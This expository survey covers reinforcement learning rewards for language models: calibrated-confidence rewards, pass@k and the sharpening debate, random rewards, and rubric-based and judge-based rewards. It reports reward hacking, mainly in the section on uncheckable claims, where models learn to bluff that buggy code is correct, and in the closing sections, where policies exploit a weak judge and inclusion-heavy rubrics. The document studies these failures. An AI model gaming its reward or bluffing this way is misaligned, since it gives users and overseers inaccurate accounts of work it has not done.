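If a model is right with probability p, its average reward is highest when its stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². On the question about primes, a model that is right 30% of the time would average 0.09 by stating 30% confidence and −0.4 by stating 100%. Greater accuracy still increases the maximum average reward, because p² rises with p. Damani and colleagues found that this reward made stated confidence much more reliable without lowering accuracy, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong rewards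 made stated confidence less reliable. This reward still requires a checker that has the right answer.

### Claims that no test can confirm

Sometimes a checker can confirm only one of two possible answers. Bottman and Oblomkov asked models whether a Python function was correct. A model can prove that a function is buggy by giving an input on which it fails, but running tests can't prove that the function is correct. A reward based on tests therefore also rewards models for calling a faulty function correct whenever the tests miss the bug.

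Here b is the reward for answering "correct", r is the reward for a valid counterexample, and p is the probability that the model's counterexample is valid. On a faulty program, bluffing always earns b, while an honest attempt earns pr on average. In any GRPO group that contains both, the update favours honesty if pr is greater than b. One of the models tested found valid counterexamples 73.5% of the time, so for that model r must be at least 1.36 times b.

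They tested this threshold in seven settings, including code, the arithmetic problems, and logic puzzles in which a model must decide whether a conclusion follows from given facts. Whenever pr/b was above 1, honesty lasted to the end of training, although in some runs it first fell sharply. When pr/b was well below 1, the models usually ended up bluffing almost every time.

Just below the threshold, the outcome depended on the checker. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. On one set of logic puzzles, with pr/b at 0.95, the share of honest verdicts fell at first in all four runs with the checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The checker rewarded only valid work, so the share of valid attempts rose from 77% to about 86%, which lifted pr/b above 1 before honest attempts disappeared.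 The lottery never rewarded improvement, and all four of its runs collapsed.

Increasing the reward for honesty helps only up to a point. When pr/b was 3, two code models labeled only about half of the correct programs as correct after training, compared with 80% and 74% before it. A ratio of 2 caused no lasting damage of this kind. Another approach was to start with a large reward for honesty and reduce it once the model had improved. On the harder logic puzzles, this kept honesty at 67% or more in three runs, at a ratio where honesty had fallen to between 4% and 15% in models trained with that ratio from the start.

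The models that collapsed could still tell the cases apart internally. On the easier logic puzzles, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity before reinforcement learning could still largely separate the two kinds of puzzle afterwards, even though the model now gave the same answer to nearly all of them. The models had at most about 4 billion parameters. The researchers rewarded unproved claims in the logic puzzles to imitate the situation with code. When they rewarded only answers with a valid proof, honesty stayed above 90%. In ordinary programming, no set of tests can prove that a program is correct.

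## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make existing answers more likely?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero became far better at competition mathematics without training on demonstrations. It may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or training may only have made it more likely to produce solutions it already found occasionally, an effect researchers call sharpening. Accuracy on one attempt can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers give the model many attempts at each problem, before and after training.

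### One attempt or sixty-four

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two questions, the one about primes and a harder one. Training raises the model's chance of answering the first correctly from 30% to 90%, but a habit that helps with that question interferes with the harder one, lowering the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 0.1%.

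| | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@64 before | Pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about primes | 30% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Harder question | 5% | 0.1% | 96% | 6% |
| Average | 18% | 45% | 98% | 53% |

The trained model scores higher when each model gets up to four attempts, and lower when each gets five or more. Researchers call this reversal a crossover. If training only makes existing answers more likely (sharpening), pass@1 should rise while pass@k at large k stays level or falls. If it adds abilities, pass@k should also rise at large k.

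### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS. They tested several model families and six reinforcement learning algorithms on tasks that included mathematics and programming. The models trained with RLVR did better at k = 1, but the base models had typically overtaken them by k = 256. On some problems, the base model found a correct line of reasoning that the trained model no longer produced. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent and narrows the range of problems a model can solve. By contrast, according to a 2026 blog post of the same title, a model given supervised tuning on a stronger model's solutions stayed well above the base model even at large k.

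*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) cites a method by Karan and Du that gets results comparable to RLVR without further training. The method repeatedly resamples a base model's answers, guided by the probabilities the model gives them. If better sampling is enough to get these results, the base model must already have been able to produce the solutions.

### Random rewards

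In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but assigned the rewards at random. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding the model for matching wrong answers raised accuracy by more than 24 points. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so whatever produced the gain must already have been in the model.

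Part of the gain may not be real. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, understated how well their models did before training. Graphcore Research gives the starting score as 49.4% in the paper and 64.3% elsewhere. Measured from the higher score, training with random rewards added about 6 points and training with correct rewards about 14, so random rewards no longer come close to matching correct ones. This correction is rough because the two starting scores come from different prompts. But *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that this model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, did much worse when its input was in the official chat format, so part of the apparent gain may come from learning to handle the format.

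The effect also depends on the model and the test. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and that Qwen2.5-Math's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after its release. Chaudhry's coin-flip rewards also made Qwen3-4B worse on newly generated problems.

Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gains that remain. Shao and colleagues point to the limit GRPO places on how much each update can change a token's probability. With random rewards, increases and decreases should cancel out on average. But if the limit is 20% and a token has a probability of 0.9, the limit stops a decrease at 0.72 and would stop an increase only at 1.08, which no probability can reach. Random rewards therefore tend to favour whatever the model already does most. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that included reasoning in the form of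 computer code, which happens to help it with mathematics.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* instead attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during pre-training. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On new problems that no model could have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

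*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It finds that the bias from the update limit is too small to provide a signal. It also reports gains for models outside the Qwen family and attributes them to how strong the model already is. On contamination, it argues that the problems used for training do not appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but this doesn't rule out the main concern, that the model memorised test problems.

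A later experiment supports the idea that random rewards bring out existing behaviour. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, so there was no problem to solve. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The instruction seems to have drawn out mathematical behaviour that some of the random updates then strengthened.

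The studies used different prompts, limits and models, and nobody has settled which explanation is right. But a rise in pass@1 on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a model learned anything from its reward. Training runs with random rewards are a useful control, and so are tests on problems written after the model's release.

### Token limits and small tests

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (2026), by Chen Yang, a statistician at Texas A&M University, shows that the crossovers depend on how long each answer may be. An answer that reaches the token limit before giving a result counts as wrong, and models tend to write longer answers before reinforcement learning than after it. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained with RLVR, with the model it started from. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 31% of the starting model's answers and 12% of the trained model's, and the trained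 model led at every k up to 64. At 16,000 tokens the curves crossed, but by no more than chance could explain. At 32,000 tokens, with few answers cut off, the trained model clearly fell behind at large k.

A tight token limit can also have the opposite effect and make the trained models look worse. On programming problems, a 2,000-token limit cut off 61 to 82% of the trained models' answers and 50% of the starting model's, and the trained models scored lower at every k. They showed no such loss with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

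Yang also points out that error bars at each k can't establish a crossover, because pass@31 and pass@32 come from nearly the same answers. He calculated a confidence band for the whole curve and counted a crossover only if the trained model was clearly ahead at some smaller k and clearly behind at some larger one. At limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only one of nine public models met this standard, narrowly, and none did after he corrected for the number of tests. The nine included four models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. The curves visibly crossed for all four, but three didn't meet the standard even before the correction.

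This doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, because a test on 1,000 problems often misses a small loss. For one of the nine models, Yang estimated that his test had a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the size he had measured, and that a reliable test would need about 8,000 problems. Adding problems improves the test far more than adding attempts at each problem.

Yang's best evidence comes from 1,060 competition problems that he had checked for overlap with DeepScaleR's training data. Each model had 128 attempts per problem and a limit of 32,000 tokens. All four models had already been tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions before reinforcement learning. In the table, a model "gains" a problem if it solves it at least once after reinforcement learning but never before, and "loses" a problem if it solves it at least once before but never after. The gains are calculated by subtraction from Yang's other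 figures.

| Model | Pass@1 before and after | Change in pass@128, in points | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60%, 68% | −2.0 | 12 | 33 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60%, 72% | −2.1 | 11 | 33 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 74%, 80% | +0.8 | 22 | 14 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74%, 78% | −0.1 | 21 | 22 |

The two models with 1.5 billion parameters have real crossovers, somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts, but the data don't support a loss for either model with 7 billion. On these competition problems, ProRL lost three times as many as it gained, even though its developers had trained it for an unusually long time on varied tasks and presented it as evidence that longer training expands what a model can solve.

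Every model both gained and lost problems, so neither adding abilities nor only making existing answers more likely fully describes the change in any of them. Some of the changes are due to chance, since a problem that a model solves once in 128 attempts on average will go unsolved in a fresh set of 128 about 37% of the time. But in an earlier test of ProRL, Yang gave the model 4,352 attempts at each of 22 lost problems, and it never solved 13 of them.

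### How a model loses a solution

Yang found that reinforcement learning improved success on hard problems on average, and that the losses at large k came from the 2 to 3% of problems on which success fell to zero. For example, ProRL's starting model solved two problems from AIME 2024 equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. One might have expected success to fall slightly on all hard problems instead, since a correct answer that rarely appears rarely earns a reward.

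On the lost problems, more than half of the trained models' attempts ended in the same wrong answer, and on about half of these problems that answer had already been the starting model's most common mistake. The models weren't running out of tokens or giving answers in the wrong format. When Yang gave ProRL the first 128 tokens of a correct solution to nine lost problems, it failed on all 288 attempts. With the first 4,096 tokens, nearly the whole solution, it succeeded only 17% of the time. In some attempts it worked out the step it needed, then expressed doubt and returned to the usual wrong answer.

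To see whether this loss of variety comes from reinforcement learning or from any further training, Yang trained five versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO with different settings on 8,000 problems. The fifth used supervised tuning on the 1,405 of those problems that came with written solutions. Yang then tested all five on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at the hardest.

| | Different answers per problem | Share of the most common answer | Problems solved in 4,096 attempts, relative to the original |
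|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.2 | 51% | |
| GRPO, four versions | 4.0 to 4.4 | 83 to 85% | 10 to 17 fewer |
| Supervised tuning | 8.6 | 69% | 24 more |

GRPO improved pass@1 about twice as much as supervised tuning, by 23 points in one version compared with 12. But all four GRPO versions fell behind the original model at around 200 attempts. Changing the number of rollouts per group or weakening the KL penalty made little difference. The supervised model's lead is statistically clear. The evidence that GRPO falls behind is weaker, because only one of the four versions met the full standard for a crossover, and by 4,096 attempts the remaining differences could each be due to chance. Supervised tuning also had written solutions to learn from, while GRPO had only final answers, so the supervised model's lead at large k partly reflects the extra information.

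### A proof and its assumptions

Liu (2026) argues in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that the trade-off is unavoidable under certain conditions. In Liu's model, a policy has a fixed list of strategies and picks one at random, with the same probabilities for every problem. Training multiplies each strategy's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its average success over all problems.

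For example, suppose that algebra solves 90 of 100 problems and only drawing a diagram solves the other 10. A model that uses algebra 60% of the time and diagrams 40% of the time has a pass@1 of 58% and a pass@8 of 99.8%. If training raises its use of algebra to 99%, pass@1 rises to 89%, but pass@8 falls to 91%, because the model now has only an 8% chance of solving a diagram problem in eight attempts.

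The first assumption is that each strategy is the only one that can solve some of the problems. The strategies' probabilities must add up to 1, so making one more likely makes another less likely, and any gain in pass@1 lowers the chance of success on some problem. The second assumption is that the hardest problems can be solved only by strategies with below-average success. If both assumptions hold, the chance of success falls on those problems, and the original model must overtake the trained one in pass@k once k is large enough. Liu also considers requiring that the chance of success not fall on any problem. This keeps the original model from overtaking the trained one, but under the first assumption it also prevents any gain in pass@1.

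Liu's paper also identifies cases where the trade-off disappears. If one strategy does at least as well as every other on every problem, training can favour it without losing anything. The trade-off can disappear even when each strategy is the best at something, because a good all-round strategy may be able to replace several specialists. If the model could adjust its probabilities separately for each problem, success would not fall on any of them.

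Real models are somewhere in between. A model reads the problem before it chooses an approach, so it can learn to draw diagrams for geometry and use algebra elsewhere, which would raise both pass@1 and pass@k. But all its choices depend on the same parameters, so an approach learned on one kind of problem can spread to another. The proof shows how a crossover can arise, but experiments are needed to test whether its assumptions hold for a given model. AceReason-Nemotron-7B's lead over 128 attempts doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets no limit on how large k may have to be before the crossover occurs.

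### When the range grows

If GRPO narrows a model mainly because of the training that came before it, a different order of training might prevent the narrowing. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way (*RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, 2026). They then gave each copy supervised tuning, reinforcement learning, or one followed by the other, using the same grade-school problems for each.

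When supervised tuning came first, it raised pass@32 considerably, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 while slightly lowering pass@32. When reinforcement learning came directly after pre-training, it raised both. Even a copy pre-trained on only 4 billion tokens went from about 2% to about 18% on pass@1, though some runs at that stage did not improve. The researchers suggest that supervised tuning has already trained the model on solutions to these same questions, so reinforcement learning finds little that is new and mostly refines what the model can already do.

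Their claim that narrowing arises only after supervised tuning is too strong. They stopped at 32 attempts, and Yang's GRPO models, which also went straight from a base model to reinforcement learning, were still ahead of the base model at 32 and fell behind only at around 200. A small model without supervised tuning also has much more to gain from reinforcement learning, including the habit of answering in the expected form. On harder competition problems, direct reinforcement learning did less well compared with supervised tuning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pre-training substantially increased the gains from direct reinforcement learning, whereas a model four times as large started higher but gained no more.

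Variety in the demonstrations also mattered. When they included about 23 different solutions to each problem instead of one, supervised tuning alone did better on pass@32 than reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues also averaged the updates from the two methods at every step. Among the recipes with a single solution per problem, this gave the best pass@32 but somewhat lower pass@1.

Help from a stronger model can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. GRPO has nothing to reinforce when the policy never solves a problem, so Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first looked for such problems by giving each model 256 attempts per problem. They picked 20 problems, half of which the model had solved only after dozens of attempts and half of which were slightly too hard for it. They tuned the model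 on a teacher's solutions to those 20, then ran GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty, and repeated the cycle three times.

Across five models and three mathematics tests, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. Two of the three tests are AIME exams with only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem on either raises a model's average by about a point. Because the new solutions came from a teacher, the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can build on a few outside examples, but not that it finds new methods unaided.

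*KARL* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning gave a search agent new abilities. Researchers at Databricks trained GLM 4.5 Air to answer questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents. One version learned to write biomedical reports, which a judge scored by how many of the expected facts they contained. After three rounds of training, the better of two reports from the trained model scored higher on average than the best of sixteen from the original. The paper describes this as solving in two attempts what the original could not solve in sixteen. But reports could earn partial credit, so the higher average shows that they improved without showing whether the trained model solved any problem the original could not.

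A second version answered questions with a single right answer, which is closer to the usual test. The researchers excluded from training any question that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts. The trained model still solved 37% of these questions at least once, and none of the questions that the original always solved became unsolvable. However, 16 attempts are too few to show that the original model couldn't solve a question. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would fail all 16 attempts 72% of the time, and would then succeed at least once in the next 16 attempts 28% of the time without any training.

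Better evidence that this agent acquired a general skill comes from a test that split its work between the original model and the trained one. During a long search, the agent has to summarise its findings so far. When the trained model wrote these summaries and the original model did the searching, accuracy rose from 44% to 54%.

Long tasks may also blur the distinction between sharpening and new ability. If a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the whole task about 35% of the time. The model could already do every step before training, but in a test with sixteen attempts, the task would almost certainly count as unsolved before training and solved after it.

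### What many attempts can prove

A correct final answer at large k may be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Lucky guesses favour models whose wrong answers vary widely, as base models' answers do. Some researchers therefore count an attempt only if its reasoning is also valid. By that measure, RLVR does improve reasoning, according to a 2026 paper that Yang cites. Guessing is less likely to succeed on formal proofs and thorough program tests than on short numerical answers.

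Repeated failure doesn't prove that a model is unable to solve a problem, either. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and no finite number of failures can rule out a solution. Calling a solution "new" after reinforcement learning can therefore only mean that the earlier model produced it too rarely for it to be found within a stated number of attempts, and whether it counts as new may change with that number.

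Researchers can also interpret the same kind of result in opposite ways. *KARL* treats a rise in scores at large k as evidence of new abilities. Bangera and Gupta followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through its RLVR training and found that pass@256 on grade-school problems rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, but they call this sharpening because the model could already solve nearly all the problems. The rise amounts to three problems out of 128, too few to support either interpretation. Their other evidence is that a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to detect planted arithmetic errors equally well throughout training. This suggests that training didn't change how the model represents such errors, though it might have changed much else about the model.

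For someone who uses the model, this distinction often matters less than how much training raises the probability of a correct answer. If that probability is one in a thousand, a person who asks once will almost never see a correct answer. They would need about 2,300 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing one, and would still have to recognise it among the wrong ones. If training raises the probability of a correct answer on one attempt to 90%, the model becomes useful for that question, whether or not it learned anything new. Rare answers matter more when a checker is available at the time of use, as in a search for a formal proof. The developer can then sample thousands of attempts and keep any that pass, although most of those attempts are wasted if the model keeps repeating one wrong answer.

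Nearly all of these experiments use open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and most test mathematics. Commercial systems are far stronger, but even when one solves an open problem, the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning contributed. Many of these systems may not be products of reinforcement learning alone, as a commenter pointed out in *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity*, a LessWrong discussion of Yue and colleagues' paper. DeepSeek-R1 mixes reinforcement learning with supervised tuning, so the comparison that isolates reinforcement learning is between DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero. Outsiders can make that comparison only because DeepSeek described each stage of training. For most commercial systems, developers have not published the intermediate models or training data details needed to do the same.

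## What can serve as the reward when no program can check the answer?

No answer key or test suite can determine whether medical advice or a summary of a legal dispute is good. A reward model can score such answers, but it reproduces mistakes in the judgments it was trained on. Developers have therefore tried other sources of reward: a language model that grades answers against a written list of criteria, a language model trained to reason before scoring, and the probability that the policy assigns to a known good answer.

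### From a constitution to a checklist

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human judgments about harmful answers with a model's judgments. They wrote a list of principles, and a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using these principles. They used the rewritten answers for supervised tuning. A model then compared pairs of answers according to a principle, and its choices replaced human comparisons about harm in training the reward model. This approach became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Because the same principles applied to every prompt, they did not specify what a good answer to a particular medical question has to contain.

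A rubric does specify this. One example in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the question of how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for dissolved salts), but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table shows five of the rubric's seven criteria and the grades for two invented answers. Answer A applies the formula and recommends all 780. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but leaves out the calculation.

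| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation, then adjusts the dose for safety | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Notes that the blood values call for caution | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | | 5/19 = 0.26 | 9/19 = 0.47 |

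The reward is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight:

r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge model decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. With a single criterion, "matches the answer key", this is the reward used in RLVR. The weights matter a great deal. Answer A recommends five times the reference dose and still earns more than half as much as answer B. In a GRPO group where every other answer meets no criterion at all, training would make answer A more probable.

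Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models use reference answers to write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the most successful version, the judge read the rubric but gave one overall score from 1 to 10 instead of marking each item. Compared with training on overall scores given without a rubric, this improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. HealthBench consists of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, and GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, so part of the larger gain may reflect biases in its grading. The multiple-choice format of GPQA-Diamond largely avoids this problem.

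A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
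| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Either a reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Much of a rubric's benefit therefore seems to come from showing the judge what a good answer contains, which a reference answer also does.

Rubrics also made judges more accurate. The researchers took approved answers to about 3,000 HealthBench prompts and edited copies to make them worse. Judges of every size preferred the approved answer to the worse copy more often when they had the rubric, and small judges improved most.

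### Judges that reason before they score

A judge model, unlike a conventional reward model, can write out an analysis before it gives a score, for example by redoing a calculation. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (March 2026) compared such judges with reward models and rule-based checkers.

The researchers had Qwen3-1.7B, the policy they wanted to improve, write 16 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the answers right or wrong. Qwen3-32B was then trained with GRPO to judge them. It wrote an analysis and a verdict, and received a reward of 1 if the verdict matched the label. The trained judge then scored the policy's rollouts on 3,000 problems whose answers are too complicated for a rule-based checker to compare reliably. The table gives the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions.

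| Source of the reward | Reference answer available | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | | 35.2% |
| Best of three reward models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | No | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge | No | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-32B as judge, without training for it | No | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B as judge, with training for it | No | 43.4% |
| Rule-based checker | Yes | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B as judge, with training for it | Yes | 43.2% |

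The best judge was four times as large as the reward models, which accounts for some of its lead, but the judge with 1.7 billion parameters also beat all three reward models. Still, writing out an analysis doesn't guarantee better rewards, since a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters led to 35.7%, no better than the best reward models.

The comparison with the rule-based checker overstates the trained judge's advantage, because the researchers chose problems that are hard to check by rule. On problems that suited the checker, training with it led to 39.6%, compared with 40.9% for training with the judge, which used the same reference answers. The judge helps mainly by making more problems usable for training.

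A judge, like a reward model, has to suit the answers it will score. Two Qwen3-32B judges trained on another model's answers instead of the policy's led to results of 40.4% and 41.1%, slightly worse than with no training as a judge. Yet both had become more accurate on answers like those in their training data.

For open-ended requests, Qwen3-1.7B compared pairs of its own answers, without any training as a judge. The policy trained on these judgments won 8.5% of its comparisons on the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a test of difficult user requests, against 6.0% for the better of two policies trained with reward models. On creative writing, a policy trained with a reward model did slightly better, with 15.8% against 14.7%. Other language models picked the winners, so the win rates don't measure human preferences.

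Judges that write out their reasoning can also be easy to fool, as Huang and colleagues found.

### The probability of a reference answer

Some tasks have a good reference answer but no reliable way to compare another answer with it. A developer can then compute a reward from the policy's own probabilities. The policy reads the prompt x and writes its reasoning z. The developer places the reference answer a* after that reasoning and calculates the probability that the policy gives it. The reward is either that probability or its logarithm:

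π(a* | x, z) or log π(a* | x, z)

Suppose the policy gives 77 a probability of 0.9 after listing the eight primes correctly and 0.05 after a list that includes 1. If the reward is the probability itself, the good reasoning earns 0.9 and the bad earns 0.05. If the reward is the log probability, they earn −0.11 and −3.0. Both rewards favour the good reasoning without requiring a judge. The plain probability equals the average reward an exact-match checker would give if the policy wrote many answers after the same reasoning, so it is less noisy than a single 0 or 1.

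Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested these rewards on two models with 3 billion parameters. On competition problems with short answers, the rewards worked about as well as a checker under greedy decoding. Qwen2.5-3B reached 55.9% with a checker's right-or-wrong rewards, 56.5% with the probability and 56.8% with the logarithm. With random sampling, the logarithm reached only 44.2%, against 55.4% for right-or-wrong rewards. The logarithm heavily penalises a policy for giving the right answer a probability near zero, so the policy learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer. Random sampling then picks wrong answers more often.

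The plain probability fails as a reward for long answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B gave the tokens of reference proofs an average log-probability of −1.18, or a probability of about 0.31 per token. At that rate, a 100-token proof has a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰. The rewards for good and bad reasoning are then almost equal, and training left the model's performance unchanged.

The logarithm avoids this problem because it adds the tokens' log-probabilities instead of multiplying their probabilities. It raised the average from −1.18 to −1.02, but supervised tuning on the same proofs did equally well. The policy had also almost stopped reasoning. It wrote only about 5 tokens before each proof, down from 226, and the formatting alone takes up that many. Training on the logarithm reinforces reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable, and it also raises the probability of that answer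 directly, as supervised tuning does. Once the policy had stopped reasoning, only the direct effect remained.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a likely cause of the initial drop in reasoning length. At the start of training, the reference answer tended to be more probable after short reasoning than after long reasoning. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty on short reasoning preserved the reasoning but gave worse results. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that Tang and colleagues did better than supervised tuning with a related reward, after about ten times as much training.

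Even a successful run would not show that the policy's proofs were valid, because the researchers measured only how probable the policy made the reference text. A correct proof that takes a different approach may do little to raise that probability, so this reward, like supervised tuning, is biased towards one wording.

Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, used no reference answer either. For each of eight rollouts, they calculated how much supervised tuning on it would change the parameters, and gave the highest reward to the rollout with the smallest change. Longer answers produce smaller changes on average, so the researchers multiplied the size of each change by the square root of the answer's length. Without this correction, answers grew longer and accuracy collapsed. Training on mathematics problems with the corrected reward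 raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on three mathematics tests from 42.6% to 69.8%, slightly above the 67.1% it reached with right-or-wrong rewards.

This reward favours outputs that already fit the model, and the gains resemble those from random rewards. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 43% on grade-school problems, while its 3-billion-parameter relative scored 68%. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at arithmetic, so much of its gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format. The training covered only mathematics and code, so the results are weak evidence about tasks that no program can check.

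### Exploiting the judge

A policy can raise its rubric score without improving if the judge credits it for criteria it hasn't met, or if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong judge model grading its answers against rubrics. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics but did not affect training. In a test before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of each.

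Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 39% at first, 65% at the end |
| Weak | Science | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| Strong | Medicine | 15 to 21%, with no upward trend |
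| Strong | Science | 19 to 28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, which a different model graded, the medical policy trained with the weak judge also stopped improving. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277, while the policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

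About a third of the wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion. For example, the fourth criterion in the bicarbonate rubric requires both a calculation and a safer dose. Answer A includes only the calculation, so wrongly giving it credit would raise its reward from 0.26 to 0.42. In other cases, the judge credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted a related statement in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

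The researchers couldn't tell from the training reward when to stop training, so they looked for a signal in the policy's probabilities. They put the rubric in the prompt, had the policy write an answer, and calculated how much less probable that answer would be without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy rubrics without seeing them. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

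In the same test, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the medical rubrics, while the policy trained with the weak judge never got above 0.38 without seeing them. The model could already meet most of the criteria, and training only had to teach it which ones to expect.

### Exploiting the rubric

A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. The panel compared the medical policy's answers from before and after training with the strong judge. Leaving out ties, it preferred the trained policy on 373 of 432 prompts when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model on 355 of the 432. The table shows the panel's average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

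| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Answers grew to almost three times their original length, and they met more of the criteria for inclusion but a slightly smaller share of the others. On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight is for avoiding things, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. This fits the explanation, but the prompts and criteria also differ in other ways, and the researchers did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

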